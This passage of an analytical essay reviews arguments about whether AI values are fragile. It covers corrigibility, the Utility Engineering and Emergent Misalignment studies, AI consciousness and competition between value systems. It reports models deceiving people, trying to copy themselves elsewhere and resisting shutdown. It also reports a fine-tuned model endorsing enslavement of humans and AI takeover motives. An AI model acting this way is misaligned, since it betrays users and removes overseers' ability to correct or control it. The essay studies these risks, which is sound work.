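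Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognize, but Carlsmith warns of a serious selection effect, since these are the easiest to find. He is more impressed by how well good behavior carries over to new situations after fairly basic training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that assistants can follow instructions in other languages even when all their instruction-following training examples were in English.

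Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count failures as evidence but ignore successes. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Anyone who took this as evidence that giving AIs good values is hard should also take the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easier.

Learning from human writing does not guarantee good values, because people write about cruelty as well as kindness. A model trained on this writing can probably predict both what a saint would say and what a torturer would say. Pretraining gives the model the concept of a good person, but later training has to make the model act like one.

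Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. By that definition, a paperclip maximizer has human-like motives if it wants paperclips as people understand them. So even if language models think entirely in human concepts, they could still want something worthless.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) claims that language models have made progress on a problem that MIRI expected to be hard. Yudkowsky and Soares each illustrated the problem with a story in which an instruction leaves out most of what the person giving it cares about. In Yudkowsky's story, you wish for your mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish in a way that kills her. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse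 tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

Barnett calls the task of supplying the rest "value identification", which means producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, roughly as accurately as an ordinary person would. He thinks GPT-4 could already do much of this in 2023. It usually gave a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and it usually followed instructions as the user intended. Developers might therefore be able to use a later model's answers as the missing function.

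The usual reply is that MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. People who make this reply often quote the slogan "The genie knows but doesn't care." A con artist, for example, may know exactly what his victims hope for and use that knowledge to rob them.

Barnett agrees that understanding human values is different from caring about them, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximizing human value. He argues that MIRI expected two separate problems: specifying the right goal and getting an AI to pursue it. He thinks language models have made it easier to specify the goal. People can ask GPT-4 for its judgments and check them against their own, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might hide its judgments or lie about them.

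His argument works well against the worry that a programmer would write down human values from memory and forget boredom. It works less well against premise 4, because a function that matches ordinary human judgment may still be unsafe to optimize. Most people can tell which rescues from a burning building are good, but nobody has practice at judging ways to arrange a galaxy. A powerful optimizer might therefore choose the arrangements that the function scores most inaccurately, a problem called extremal Goodhart.

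Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgment, and he plausibly reads Yudkowsky's story as being about judgments that an ordinary person's brain already contains. But whether human-level judgment is good enough for an AI with vast power does not depend on what Yudkowsky meant in his early essays.

In a follow-up a year later, Barnett put less weight on what models know and more on what they do. He wrote that people around 2015 feared an AI that would follow a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This behavior is better evidence of something like caring than knowledge is, but people rarely give chatbots instructions that leave much room for extreme behavior.

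Belrose and Pope think that attributing goals to an AI just describes patterns in its behavior, and they doubt that there is any further fact about what it cares about. They discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is trying to catch flies or small black dots. In a pond where most small black dots are flies, the frog does equally well either way. Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer, and that if an AI behaves well in every situation it is likely to encounter, it is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters.

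That may be all we need from a chatbot, but premise 4 is about an agent powerful enough to remake its environment. A frog with that much power might fill its pond with flies or with black dots, and if it chose dots it would starve.

Another of their examples is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that if the system generated more plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but it would not hack its server or blackmail the hospital's managers. They conclude that a system with a simple internal objective need not scheme, which seems right. But the example also illustrates value fragility, because the patients never get their operations, and a civilization run the same way could be peaceful and still have almost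 no value.

### Whether an AI's motives have to be exactly right

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI trained by current methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. The book claims that the world this AI most wants will be worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligent AI will be able to create it. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly predicts that, by default, the outcomes AIs care about will not include anything good, such as fun, love, art, beauty or consciousness.

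Yudkowsky has since commented that the book does not rely much on his old argument about fragility, because current methods are too crude to produce even a near miss. An example of a near miss would be an AI that cared about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He now expects an AI to learn some parts of the right goal roughly well enough for training, and then to find that the best way to satisfy them is nothing like what people intended. If he is right, it matters more whether we will get a near miss than whether one would be good enough.

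*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. We can't infer from the analogy how strange an AI's drives will be. But Carlsmith thinks it plausible that they will be strange, and his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not depend on denying this.

Carlsmith also accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile, but denies that people need to build an AI that optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals of its own. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between a sovereign AI, which people could trust to run the universe without ever correcting it, and a corrigible AI, which has imperfect values but does what people ask and does not try to take over.

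A sovereign AI has to want the right outcomes, but a corrigible AI mainly has to reject certain actions. Carlsmith compares a corrigible AI to an honest person who won't tell a lie now, even if telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies later. She rejects an action because it would be a lie, not because she is trying to minimize how many lies she or anyone else tells.

Carlsmith suspects that motives of this kind tolerate more error. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI might still reject every lie that would help it take over, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can usually both be trusted. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing pictures of cats, as opposed to creating the most catlike picture possible. A program with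 a fairly odd concept of a cat can still recognize nearly every cat, but those oddities may dominate the picture it rates as most catlike.

He notes that people have argued for the fragility of value, but nobody has made a comparable case for the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that an AI whose principles were slightly off would probably seize power despite behaving perfectly in training, not just that it would do something odd in some situation.

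Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if an AI has many drives, at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The AI might dislike the means, fear the consequences of failure, or be fairly content with what it has. These considerations could outweigh a slight desire for more, unless taking over is so easy that the AI would give up almost nothing by doing it.

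Carlsmith admits his approach has problems. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and these goals will conflict with the restrictions on how the AIs may pursue them. An AI that won't lie might find a way to take over without lying. An AI might also give its restrictions too little weight to stop it when the stakes are high, or so much weight that it becomes useless. It might also be scheming. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AIs with strange drives, and he wants people to use earlier, weaker AIs to find a better option.

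If Carlsmith is right, humans may be able to keep control of AIs whose values are wrong, but that is no reason to think a future controlled by those AIs would be good. A corrigible AI's strange values do little harm because humans still make the important decisions. If those humans later handed the future over to it, its own view of what is worth creating would matter a great deal, and Carlsmith accepts that current methods are not good enough to get that view right.

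### The preferences of current models

Researchers can test what current models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and had them choose the one they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

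They then checked whether a single scale could explain each model's answers. They gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

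Larger models had more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a coin toss decided each preference, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time, so their preferences predicted many of their free choices but far from all.

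The preferences of larger models were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learn from much of the same text. We would not expect this similarity if training picked goals at random from a vast space. It suggests that different AIs may end up with similar values, which would be good or bad depending on what those values are.

Some of what they found was disturbing. To compare the worth that a model places on different lives, they asked it about various numbers of people and fitted the curve

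U(N) = a ln N + b

for each group, where N is the number of people. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

We should be careful with these exchange rates. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope a, but their values of b differ by 0.23. Then one life in the favored country is worth e^(0.23/a) lives in the other. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1, but if a is 0.1, it is about 10 to 1. A model that slightly favors one country, and whose answers depend little on the number of people, will therefore seem to value some lives far more than others. The method also doesn't let a model rate two outcomes as equally good, though an indifferent model should split its answers evenly.

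Even if we take the figures at face value, the values they imply are not much like those of a paperclip maximizer. An AI that valued Japanese lives ten times as much as American ones would be terribly unjust, but it would still care about people. A future that followed its preferences might lose a lot of value without becoming worthless.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, though some capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes had a similar, moderately favorable attitude to other kinds of power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strongest ones, had been reversed. The researchers stress that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. They also changed a model's preferences by training it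 to match a simulated assembly of American citizens. This reduced its political bias, including on new questions.

Other experiments show that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior much more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. When asked about topics unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples explained that they wanted the flawed code for a computer security class. Researchers at OpenAI later reproduced the effect and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most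 of it.

The model seems to have learned something about what sort of character writes bad code without telling anyone, rather than just learning to write bad code. This is worrying because developers could accidentally damage a model's values. But it also suggests that a model's bad traits tend to occur together. If its good traits do too, developers might not have to teach it every human value separately, and it would be less likely to learn all but one.

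In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such findings make weak AIs look more useful than they had expected. But they doubt that a model's representation of goodness matches actual goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to discovering uncomfortable truths. They expect that if a superintelligence pushed the world as far as possible toward what that representation favors, the result would not be good. Their example is a fairly mild error, and a very conformist civilization would not obviously be worthless. But such errors could add up, and we can't learn how many there are from an experiment on a chatbot.

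When Carlsmith surveyed how models misbehave, researchers had caught models deceiving people, trying to copy themselves elsewhere and resisting shutdown. Most of these models seemed to be trying to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless, or to act out a recognizable character. He knew of no case in which a model reasoned that its favorite world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore take over. But he found some of the models' reasoning in tests by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research creepily alien, and he warned that the pattern could change fast.

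### More power and more time to reflect

These models had little power when researchers tested them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have so many more options. Birth control exposed the gap between what people want and having descendants. Similarly, the power to build whatever it likes might expose strange preferences in a model that makes sensible choices about parrots and paintings.

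Carlsmith thinks developers can reduce this problem by testing an AI thoroughly at one level of ability before they give it more dangerous options. Early humans evolved without ever being offered contraceptives, which would have shown what they really wanted, but developers can put a model in thousands of unusual situations and watch what it does. This is a good answer for an AI that people intend to supervise, but it is much less helpful for one that will run a civilization, because no test can give a model control of a galaxy and then take it away. Carlsmith himself calls the amount of generalization an AI would need to act well forever, through every change in its own psychology, "intimidatingly large".

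An AI's values might also change as it reflects on them. Value fragility is about the values an agent would hold after reflection, and the answers a model gives today may be a poor guide to those. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does. If a more capable successor noticed this kind of conflict in itself, it might decide that its choices were biased and correct them, as a fair-minded person would. Or it might decide that it had merely learned to say the denial, and keep choosing as before.

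## Would an AI civilization contain anyone whose life matters?

Even if an AI's goals stayed strange after long reflection, the future it controlled could contain a great many good lives. An AI civilization might have value because of what the AIs pursue, such as art or other people's happiness. It might also have value because the AIs themselves are moral patients whose lives go well, even if they spend those lives on something pointless.

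In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a guard to protect her children. The guard does the work, the parent's love directs it, and the children are what she values. Most workers today work partly for themselves, so we rarely need to distinguish who does the work, what motivates it, and what is valued. In an AI civilization, these three could be entirely separate. If the AIs that do the work can feel, their lives matter even if the goal they work toward has no value.

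Premise 5 of the fragility argument is that large amounts of this kind of value won't arise by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their book. They think the main reason to expect any specific feature of minds to exist in the distant future is that something wants it there. Carlsmith's talk starts from a similar assumption, though he says it isn't obvious.

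### Barnett's case for indifference

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who had earlier argued that language models make human values easier to specify, challenged the assumption that an unaligned AI civilization would have little moral value.

1. A total utilitarian cares how much wellbeing there is, not whether the beings who have it share human preferences.
2. Unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and get satisfaction from reaching their goals, even if those goals look arbitrary to us.
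3. Few humans try to fill the universe with happy beings, so AIs that share human preferences would not do much of this either.
4. A total utilitarian therefore has no strong reason to expect more wellbeing from aligned AIs than from unaligned ones.

Barnett supports step 2 by pointing out that people already get real satisfaction from odd goals. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip. He also doubts that AIs trained on human writing would want anything as alien as paperclips.

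For step 3, Barnett notes that when people bring conscious beings into existence on a large scale, they usually do it for some other purpose, such as eating them. Most people also want to leave wild habitats alone, whereas a utilitarian might want to reduce animal suffering there or use the land to run happy digital minds. Barnett expects that if alignment succeeds, people will mainly use AI to make themselves and their families richer. A small, very rich human population might then contain less total wellbeing than a huge population of AIs who each consume much less.

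He disputes the argument that an AI takeover would be as bad for the long-term future as an asteroid that killed everyone. The asteroid might leave the reachable universe empty, whereas the AIs would probably settle it. He doesn't conclude that people should stop working on alignment, because unaligned AIs might kill everyone alive, which would be terrible for those people, and aligned AIs could make them healthier and richer.

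### Would the AIs feel anything?

Barnett's main evidence for AI consciousness is that consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, but their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in the two lineages, it is probably not a rare accident. Barnett adds that many theories describe consciousness as a kind of information processing that AIs could also perform. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever information it broadcasts to many of its parts at once.

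But engineers may not use the solution that evolution repeatedly finds. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, and all flapped their wings, but airliners don't. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about producing light, which fireflies do with a chemical in their own cells, anglerfish with glowing bacteria, and people with light bulbs. They guess that most AIs smarter than humans would not be conscious, just as the chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human players without feeling anything.

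They also cite AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner, as evidence that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. The definition fits on one line, and none of its steps appears to involve feeling. This is weak evidence because AIXI would need infinite computing power, and consciousness might be useful precisely because real minds have limited computing power.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave Barnett a more specific reason for doubt. An animal has to act and learn with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to manage that. In the usual method of training a neural network, a separate algorithm scores the network's output and adjusts the network. The network never receives that score as an input, so it is hard to see how the score could feel good or bad to it. Shah gave about a 20% chance that something like this is right, though he called the number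 made up.

We know very little about whether existing AIs are conscious. A chatbot's claim to have feelings is poor evidence that it does, because developers train it to imitate people, who often make such claims. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning to predict people might lead an AI to copy some of the machinery behind human feelings, but they don't expect it to copy enough.

Carlsmith gives a better argument that machines could be conscious in principle in ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition*. He asks you to imagine opening up your head and finding a computer made of gold, which someone then replaces with silver, piece by piece, while it runs the same program. You would behave as before and still say that you were conscious. No step in the program checks for gold, so whatever process led you to believe that you were conscious would still lead you to believe it, and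 it would be strange if that belief had become false.

Carlsmith finds this convincing for gold and silver computers but warns that real brains may be different. A brain relies on the exact properties of its molecules, such as ATP, which supplies its cells with energy, so it may be physically impossible to swap its parts for electronic ones without changing how it works. He also takes seriously the objection that a simulated brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. He still thinks digital consciousness is very plausible.

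If AIs are conscious, there could be many of them. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, one brain would take about 16,000 years to perform the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, a 2025 language model. Nobody knows whether computation is a good measure of experience, and Carlsmith advises against relying much on these numbers. But he expects that biological brains will eventually perform only a tiny share of civilization's computation, so nearly all lives that matter could be digital.

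### A civilization of conscious paperclip makers

Suppose Barnett is right about consciousness, and the future belongs to trillions of AIs that can feel and that want only to make paperclips.

For a hedonist, the value of a future spent making paperclips depends on how making them feels. If each new paperclip brings a burst of joy, this future could be wonderful. But conscious beings aren't always happy. Evolution gave humans pleasures that fade, because an animal that stayed content after one meal would starve. An AI with a similar design might spend most of its existence wanting the next paperclip and very little of it enjoying the last one.

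A desire theorist thinks it is good for the AIs to get what they want. If she also thinks that unconscious agents have desires that matter, this is true even if the AIs feel nothing. However, she has to decide how to count individuals. A galaxy might contain one satisfied individual if it is run by a single AI with one desire, or a trillion if it is run by a trillion separate AIs. An AI that only wants paperclips will choose whichever arrangement produces more paperclips.

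An objective-list theorist will probably give a mixed verdict. The AIs may know a lot of physics and achieve extraordinary feats of engineering, but they have no interest in beauty and may be loyal to each other only while it helps production. Some philosophers also think an achievement is worth less if its aim is trivial.

On each of these views, a future with conscious paperclip makers could be much better than the lifeless one in the standard example. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to this. They think it possible, though quite unlikely, that AIs would kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilization of their own, and they say this would be less tragic than a complete wasteland.

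But that future would have to last, and AIs that want as many paperclips as possible have no reason to keep the paperclip makers once the other raw materials run out. The makers contain matter that could become paperclips, so they will turn themselves into paperclips too. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect AIs to end by "consuming themselves to add one last point to their tally." If the AIs instead wanted to enjoy making paperclips, like people with a hobby, they would have a reason to keep themselves alive and happy, but they would no longer be paperclip maximizers.

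### Where most of the resources would go

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett in comments that he expects almost all the value of the future to come from agents who deliberately create it, and very little from the experiences workers happen to have. He expects a rich civilization to use only a tiny fraction of its computing power for economic production, and only some of that to involve minds that matter morally. Lives designed to be good could also contain far more value per unit of computation than lives designed for work.

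Two goals rarely overlap much by chance. In a discussion of his essay on the moral value of unaligned AI, Paul Christiano considered an AI that wants certain things to exist that happen to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He thought that even this would probably not produce significant value, "because no one is optimizing for it."

The table illustrates Greenblatt's reply with invented numbers. Each civilization has 1,000 units of resources. A unit spent on conscious workers produces 1 unit of value as a by-product, and a unit spent on deliberately creating good lives produces 100. Resources spent on anything else produce no value.

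| Civilization | Spent on workers | Spent on good lives | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that want only paperclips | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The same AIs with a huge workforce | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Humans who care mostly about good lives | 10 | 600 | 60,010 |
| Humans who care slightly about good lives | 10 | 1 | 110 |
| Humans who care only about other things | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If humans would spend most of their resources on good lives, the happiness of an AI workforce matters little by comparison. Even humans who devote only a thousandth of their resources to good lives produce eleven times as much value as the AIs in the first row. But they produce much less than AIs with a huge conscious workforce, and humans who care only about other things produce no more than the paperclip makers.

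The comparison also changes if AIs might want to create good lives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they would spend their resources like the humans in the third row, and that they would otherwise be like the AIs in the first. The expected value of AI control is then 6,010, compared with only 1,010 for humans who were certain to spend 1% of their resources on good lives. Greenblatt therefore shows that by-products are probably not the main issue, but he still needs a reason to think humans are more likely than AIs to aim at good lives.

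Barnett objects that the contrast between deliberate altruism and ordinary consumption is misleading. If an AI makes itself ecstatically happy for selfish reasons, a utilitarian should be as pleased as if it had made another AI happy. He is right, and an AI that wanted its own happiness could create a lot of value.

Greenblatt answers that selfish beings tend to be few. About ten billion humans who spend whole galaxies on their own pleasure would produce far less happiness than those galaxies could support. Barnett points out that this is also a reason not to rely on selfish humans. Greenblatt is less sure how many selfish AIs there would be, but he suspects that current training methods give AIs preferences about what happens in the world, with no special concern for their own experiences.

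### Who would try to create good lives?

Greenblatt expects humans to do better than their present behavior suggests. People will have a very long time to reflect, with advice from minds much smarter than their own, and rich people already give away a large share of their wealth for purposes they claim are altruistic. He also thinks a small group of altruists could have a disproportionate influence.

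Suppose people with 10% of the wealth want to create as many good lives as possible, and everyone else mainly wants status. The second group might compete for land on Earth or for the most beautiful stars. Owning an ordinary star in a distant galaxy brings little status, so the first group could buy most of the universe cheaply and end up with much more than 10% of all resources.

Barnett is skeptical, and complains that people in this debate often claim, without looking at how humans behave, that humans become kinder as they get richer or that their values converge when they reflect. The complaint is fair, but Greenblatt's example doesn't depend on most people becoming kinder. It requires only a minority who care about distant resources and a majority who don't mind selling them.

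Shah uses a toy model to give a simpler reason to prefer human control. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours. If an aligned AI weights all human values equally, yours gets a weight of 1/1,000. If an unaligned AI instead has S values picked at random from the million, yours has an S/1,000,000 chance of being among them, and gets a weight of 1/S if it is. Its expected weight is therefore one in a million, whatever S is. Anyone who has a value that some humans share should therefore expect it to get less weight from an AI with random values than from an aligned one.

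The model assumes that AI values are no more likely than chance to match yours. Barnett thinks many kinds of mind might arrive at utilitarianism, because its aim of creating lots of good experiences is simple and any conscious mind knows what a good experience is. He compares it to the pyramid, a simple shape that many civilizations might come up with. Shah replies that simplicity can't be the whole explanation for human utilitarians, who also feel pleasure, pain and empathy. An AI that understood the idea perfectly but lacked these feelings might have no interest in acting on it.

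In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence has a "significantly less" than 50% chance of caring about consciousness, and an even lower chance of caring about happy experiences. They wouldn't be shocked if one did, though, since pleasure is a less peculiar thing to want than, for example, humor.

For a hedonist, that estimate is surprisingly hopeful. If there were a 10% chance that AIs would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, the expected value of AI control would be at least a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill guessed that a future in which humanity survives would achieve less than a tenth. The comparison is very rough, because an AI could care about happiness without caring about it much. Greenblatt also thinks two agents who both tried to create good experiences might disagree so much about which are best that each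 would consider the other's future 100 times worse than its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares would not be reassured, because they aren't hedonists. They say that galaxies full of tiny brains in constant bliss would be a terrible tragedy compared with the varied, caring civilization that could have existed. So their case for fearing AI control is strongest for people who agree that a good future needs more than pleasure.

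### Losing consciousness through competition

A civilization might start with many conscious members and lose them later. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Nick Bostrom imagines this happening to minds that run on computers and hand over more and more of their mental tasks to specialized programs. A mind that buys a better planning program would outcompete one that does its own planning, and after enough of these replacements there might be nobody left who feels anything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the result "a Disneyland with no children," meaning a society of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

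Competition could marginalize conscious minds even if nobody wants to get rid of consciousness. Suppose companies run by unconscious programs grow 1% faster each year than companies run by conscious ones. If the two groups start out the same size, the unconscious group will be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 years. This happens only if consciousness puts a company at a disadvantage. It can't happen if any mind capable of managing a company has to be conscious, because there would then be no unconscious competitors.

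Carlsmith's talk separates two problems that are often confused. The first is that competition can leave everyone worse off than they could have been. If several civilizations race to settle the universe, they may burn huge amounts of fuel to get ahead, even though all of them would prefer to go slower. They can solve this by making an agreement they can enforce. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced technology will make such agreements easier.

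The harder problem is that some values may help their holders outcompete others. Christiano has discussed the "strategy-stealing assumption" that good agents can avoid this disadvantage by copying whatever works for their rivals. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can gather resources in the same ways, then use them for happy lives instead of paperclips.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a civilization of "locusts", which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither a utilitarian nor a paperclip maximizer would copy them, because both need the galaxy's resources to make what they value, whether happy lives or paperclips. The locusts also have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, since they want to burn galaxies.

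A 1% advantage in speed could be decisive. On a billion-year journey, the faster travelers arrive almost ten million years early, and if both sides start from the same place, the locusts will reach every galaxy first. One commenter on the talk is less worried, because he thinks there is about an 80% chance that a civilization in space could easily defend what it holds. On his estimate, ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. But a strong defense also helps locusts keep whatever they reach first, so the good civilization can hold most of the universe only if it can also travel about as fast as they do without burning everything it finds.

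Good values could be a disadvantage in other ways too. A civilization that refuses to lie might lose to a dishonest rival. One that looks after fragile biological humans has more to defend, and if it stops to think about what is worth doing, its rivals may claim other star systems first.

Carlsmith doubts that a world of locusts would be completely worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they may be superintelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, there would be a lot of consciousness among them. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Locusts might still cooperate because it is useful, but that would give them no reason to be kind to the weak. He compares such a future to nature today, which some people find magnificent and others horrifying.

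The obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locusts, but this might take an extremely powerful government, which could itself become tyrannical or stop all further progress. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need much of this control anyway. He assumes that people have already aligned their AIs, so human control does not remove the problem. The problem also weakens the case for dividing power among many AIs, because a single ruler with good values can keep conscious beings around even if they are slightly inefficient.

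### Suffering that nobody intends

If an indifferent AI could create happy workers by accident, it could also create miserable ones. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behavior, and that a superintelligence might build worker robots or programs that feel pain if this were the most efficient way to control them. Humans have some empathy because it helped their ancestors live together. A superintelligence with no rivals and no need for friends might have no empathy, in which case its workers' suffering would give it no reason to choose a different design.

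The amount of suffering would depend partly on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If even a basic learning program can suffer, an AI could create astronomical numbers of victims without noticing. There would probably be fewer if suffering requires sophisticated self-awareness.

Factory farming shows that enormous amounts of suffering can arise as a by-product. Farmers want cheap meat and don't want their animals to suffer, but the animals suffer anyway. This is a problem for any version of premise 5 that says morally important things never arise in quantity unless someone aims at them. The premise is more plausible for a civilization with very advanced technology, because a superintelligence may be able to design workers without feelings, whereas farmers can't raise chickens that grow as usual but feel nothing.

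Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most efficient way to make decisions almost certainly doesn't involve pleasure and pain. If they are right, an AI that cares about neither would produce a future with very little suffering or joy. Barnett's argument suggests otherwise, because if capable minds tend to have feelings, some of those feelings may be bad. One commenter on his essay suggested that smart AIs might not need pain, since they could foresee damage and avoid it, but that fear and stress might still be useful to them.

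Suppose the workers' lives in the earlier table are as bad as they were previously good, so that each unit spent on workers subtracts 1. The humans who care mostly about good lives still produce 59,990 units of value, and a total utilitarian would hardly notice the difference. But the AIs that want only paperclips produce −10, which is worse than an empty universe. With a huge workforce, they produce −600.

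Human control might not prevent this. Sotala and Gloor also consider a superintelligence whose designers taught it to care only about humans, or only about minds sufficiently like theirs. It would do everything its designers asked and look after every human, while ignoring the suffering of the digital minds that did the work.

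## Whose values set the standard, and would other minds come to share them?

People can care about minds very different from their own, so an AI that looked after every human while digital minds suffered would fail by a standard that many humans accept. Critics of the fragility argument think its supporters are similarly narrow, and ask why human standards should determine whether a future has value. When Yudkowsky calls an AI's future worthless, he means worthless by human standards, but a paperclip maximizer would judge a galaxy full of happy people equally worthless by its own.

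### Is the standard too human?

In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky's standard is what people would come to value if they knew more, thought for longer and understood themselves better. This is broader than resemblance to us, which one version of the complaint says the argument favors. We might learn to appreciate an alien civilization that seemed completely bizarre at first.

Nate Soares defended the same position in a 2023 essay, arguing that minds don't acquire such cosmopolitan values automatically. He likes vanilla ice cream but doesn't need an AI to like it too. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever they enjoy instead. He thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI shares this desire for others to have what they enjoy. In his parable, human explorers may wish an ant queen well, but that doesn't make her care about them. Her drones would happily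 murder the explorers and lay eggs in their corpses, but settle for trade because the humans are too strong. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply that only humans think so.

Soares argues that an AI could have complicated values, as some people hope it will, and still create a future without moral value. In his story, an AI with no feelings fills galaxy after galaxy with extremely complex puppet shows, no two alike, that nobody watches.

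The critics might reply that a cosmopolitan standard is still a human one, with no authority over an AI. Soares thinks that any standard a person uses must connect to something in her own mind, including the standard a critic uses to call the argument parochial. A citizen can sincerely reject nationalism, and her view isn't nationalist just because she is a citizen. That seems right, so we can judge the future by our own values without favoring our own kind.

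But this reply makes it harder to be confident about the verdict. If people would come to value many things that now seem bizarre, we can't conclude from the strangeness of an AI's project that they would still find it pointless after a million years of thought. The puppet shows are an easy case because nobody experiences them. A civilization of conscious AIs absorbed in something we don't understand is much harder to judge.

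### An AI that cares slightly

Paul Christiano agrees that an AI would not acquire cosmopolitan values by default, but he disputes the narrower claim that it would care so little about existing people that it would kill them all for their atoms. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to satisfying those wants. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He finds their confidence surprising because humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, would by his estimate devote at least a million times more.

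Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to roughly ten features of our history. For example, our ancestors had to trade favors, weren't smart enough to keep exact accounts of them, and used their own feelings to predict other people's. He thinks AIs are very unlikely to repeat this history. Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks a long list of separate causes suggests that kindness can arise in many ways. If each of ten features had a 20% chance of appearing in another kind of mind, the chance of slight kindness would be 89% if any one feature were enough, but one in ten million if all ten were needed. Christiano thinks the causes look more like separate contributions than a set of joint requirements, and he adds that developers train AIs to imitate people and to seem kind.

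The opposing argument he takes most seriously is that evolution shaped human motives before humans were very smart, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and that this training might eventually remove any kindness. He replies that this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

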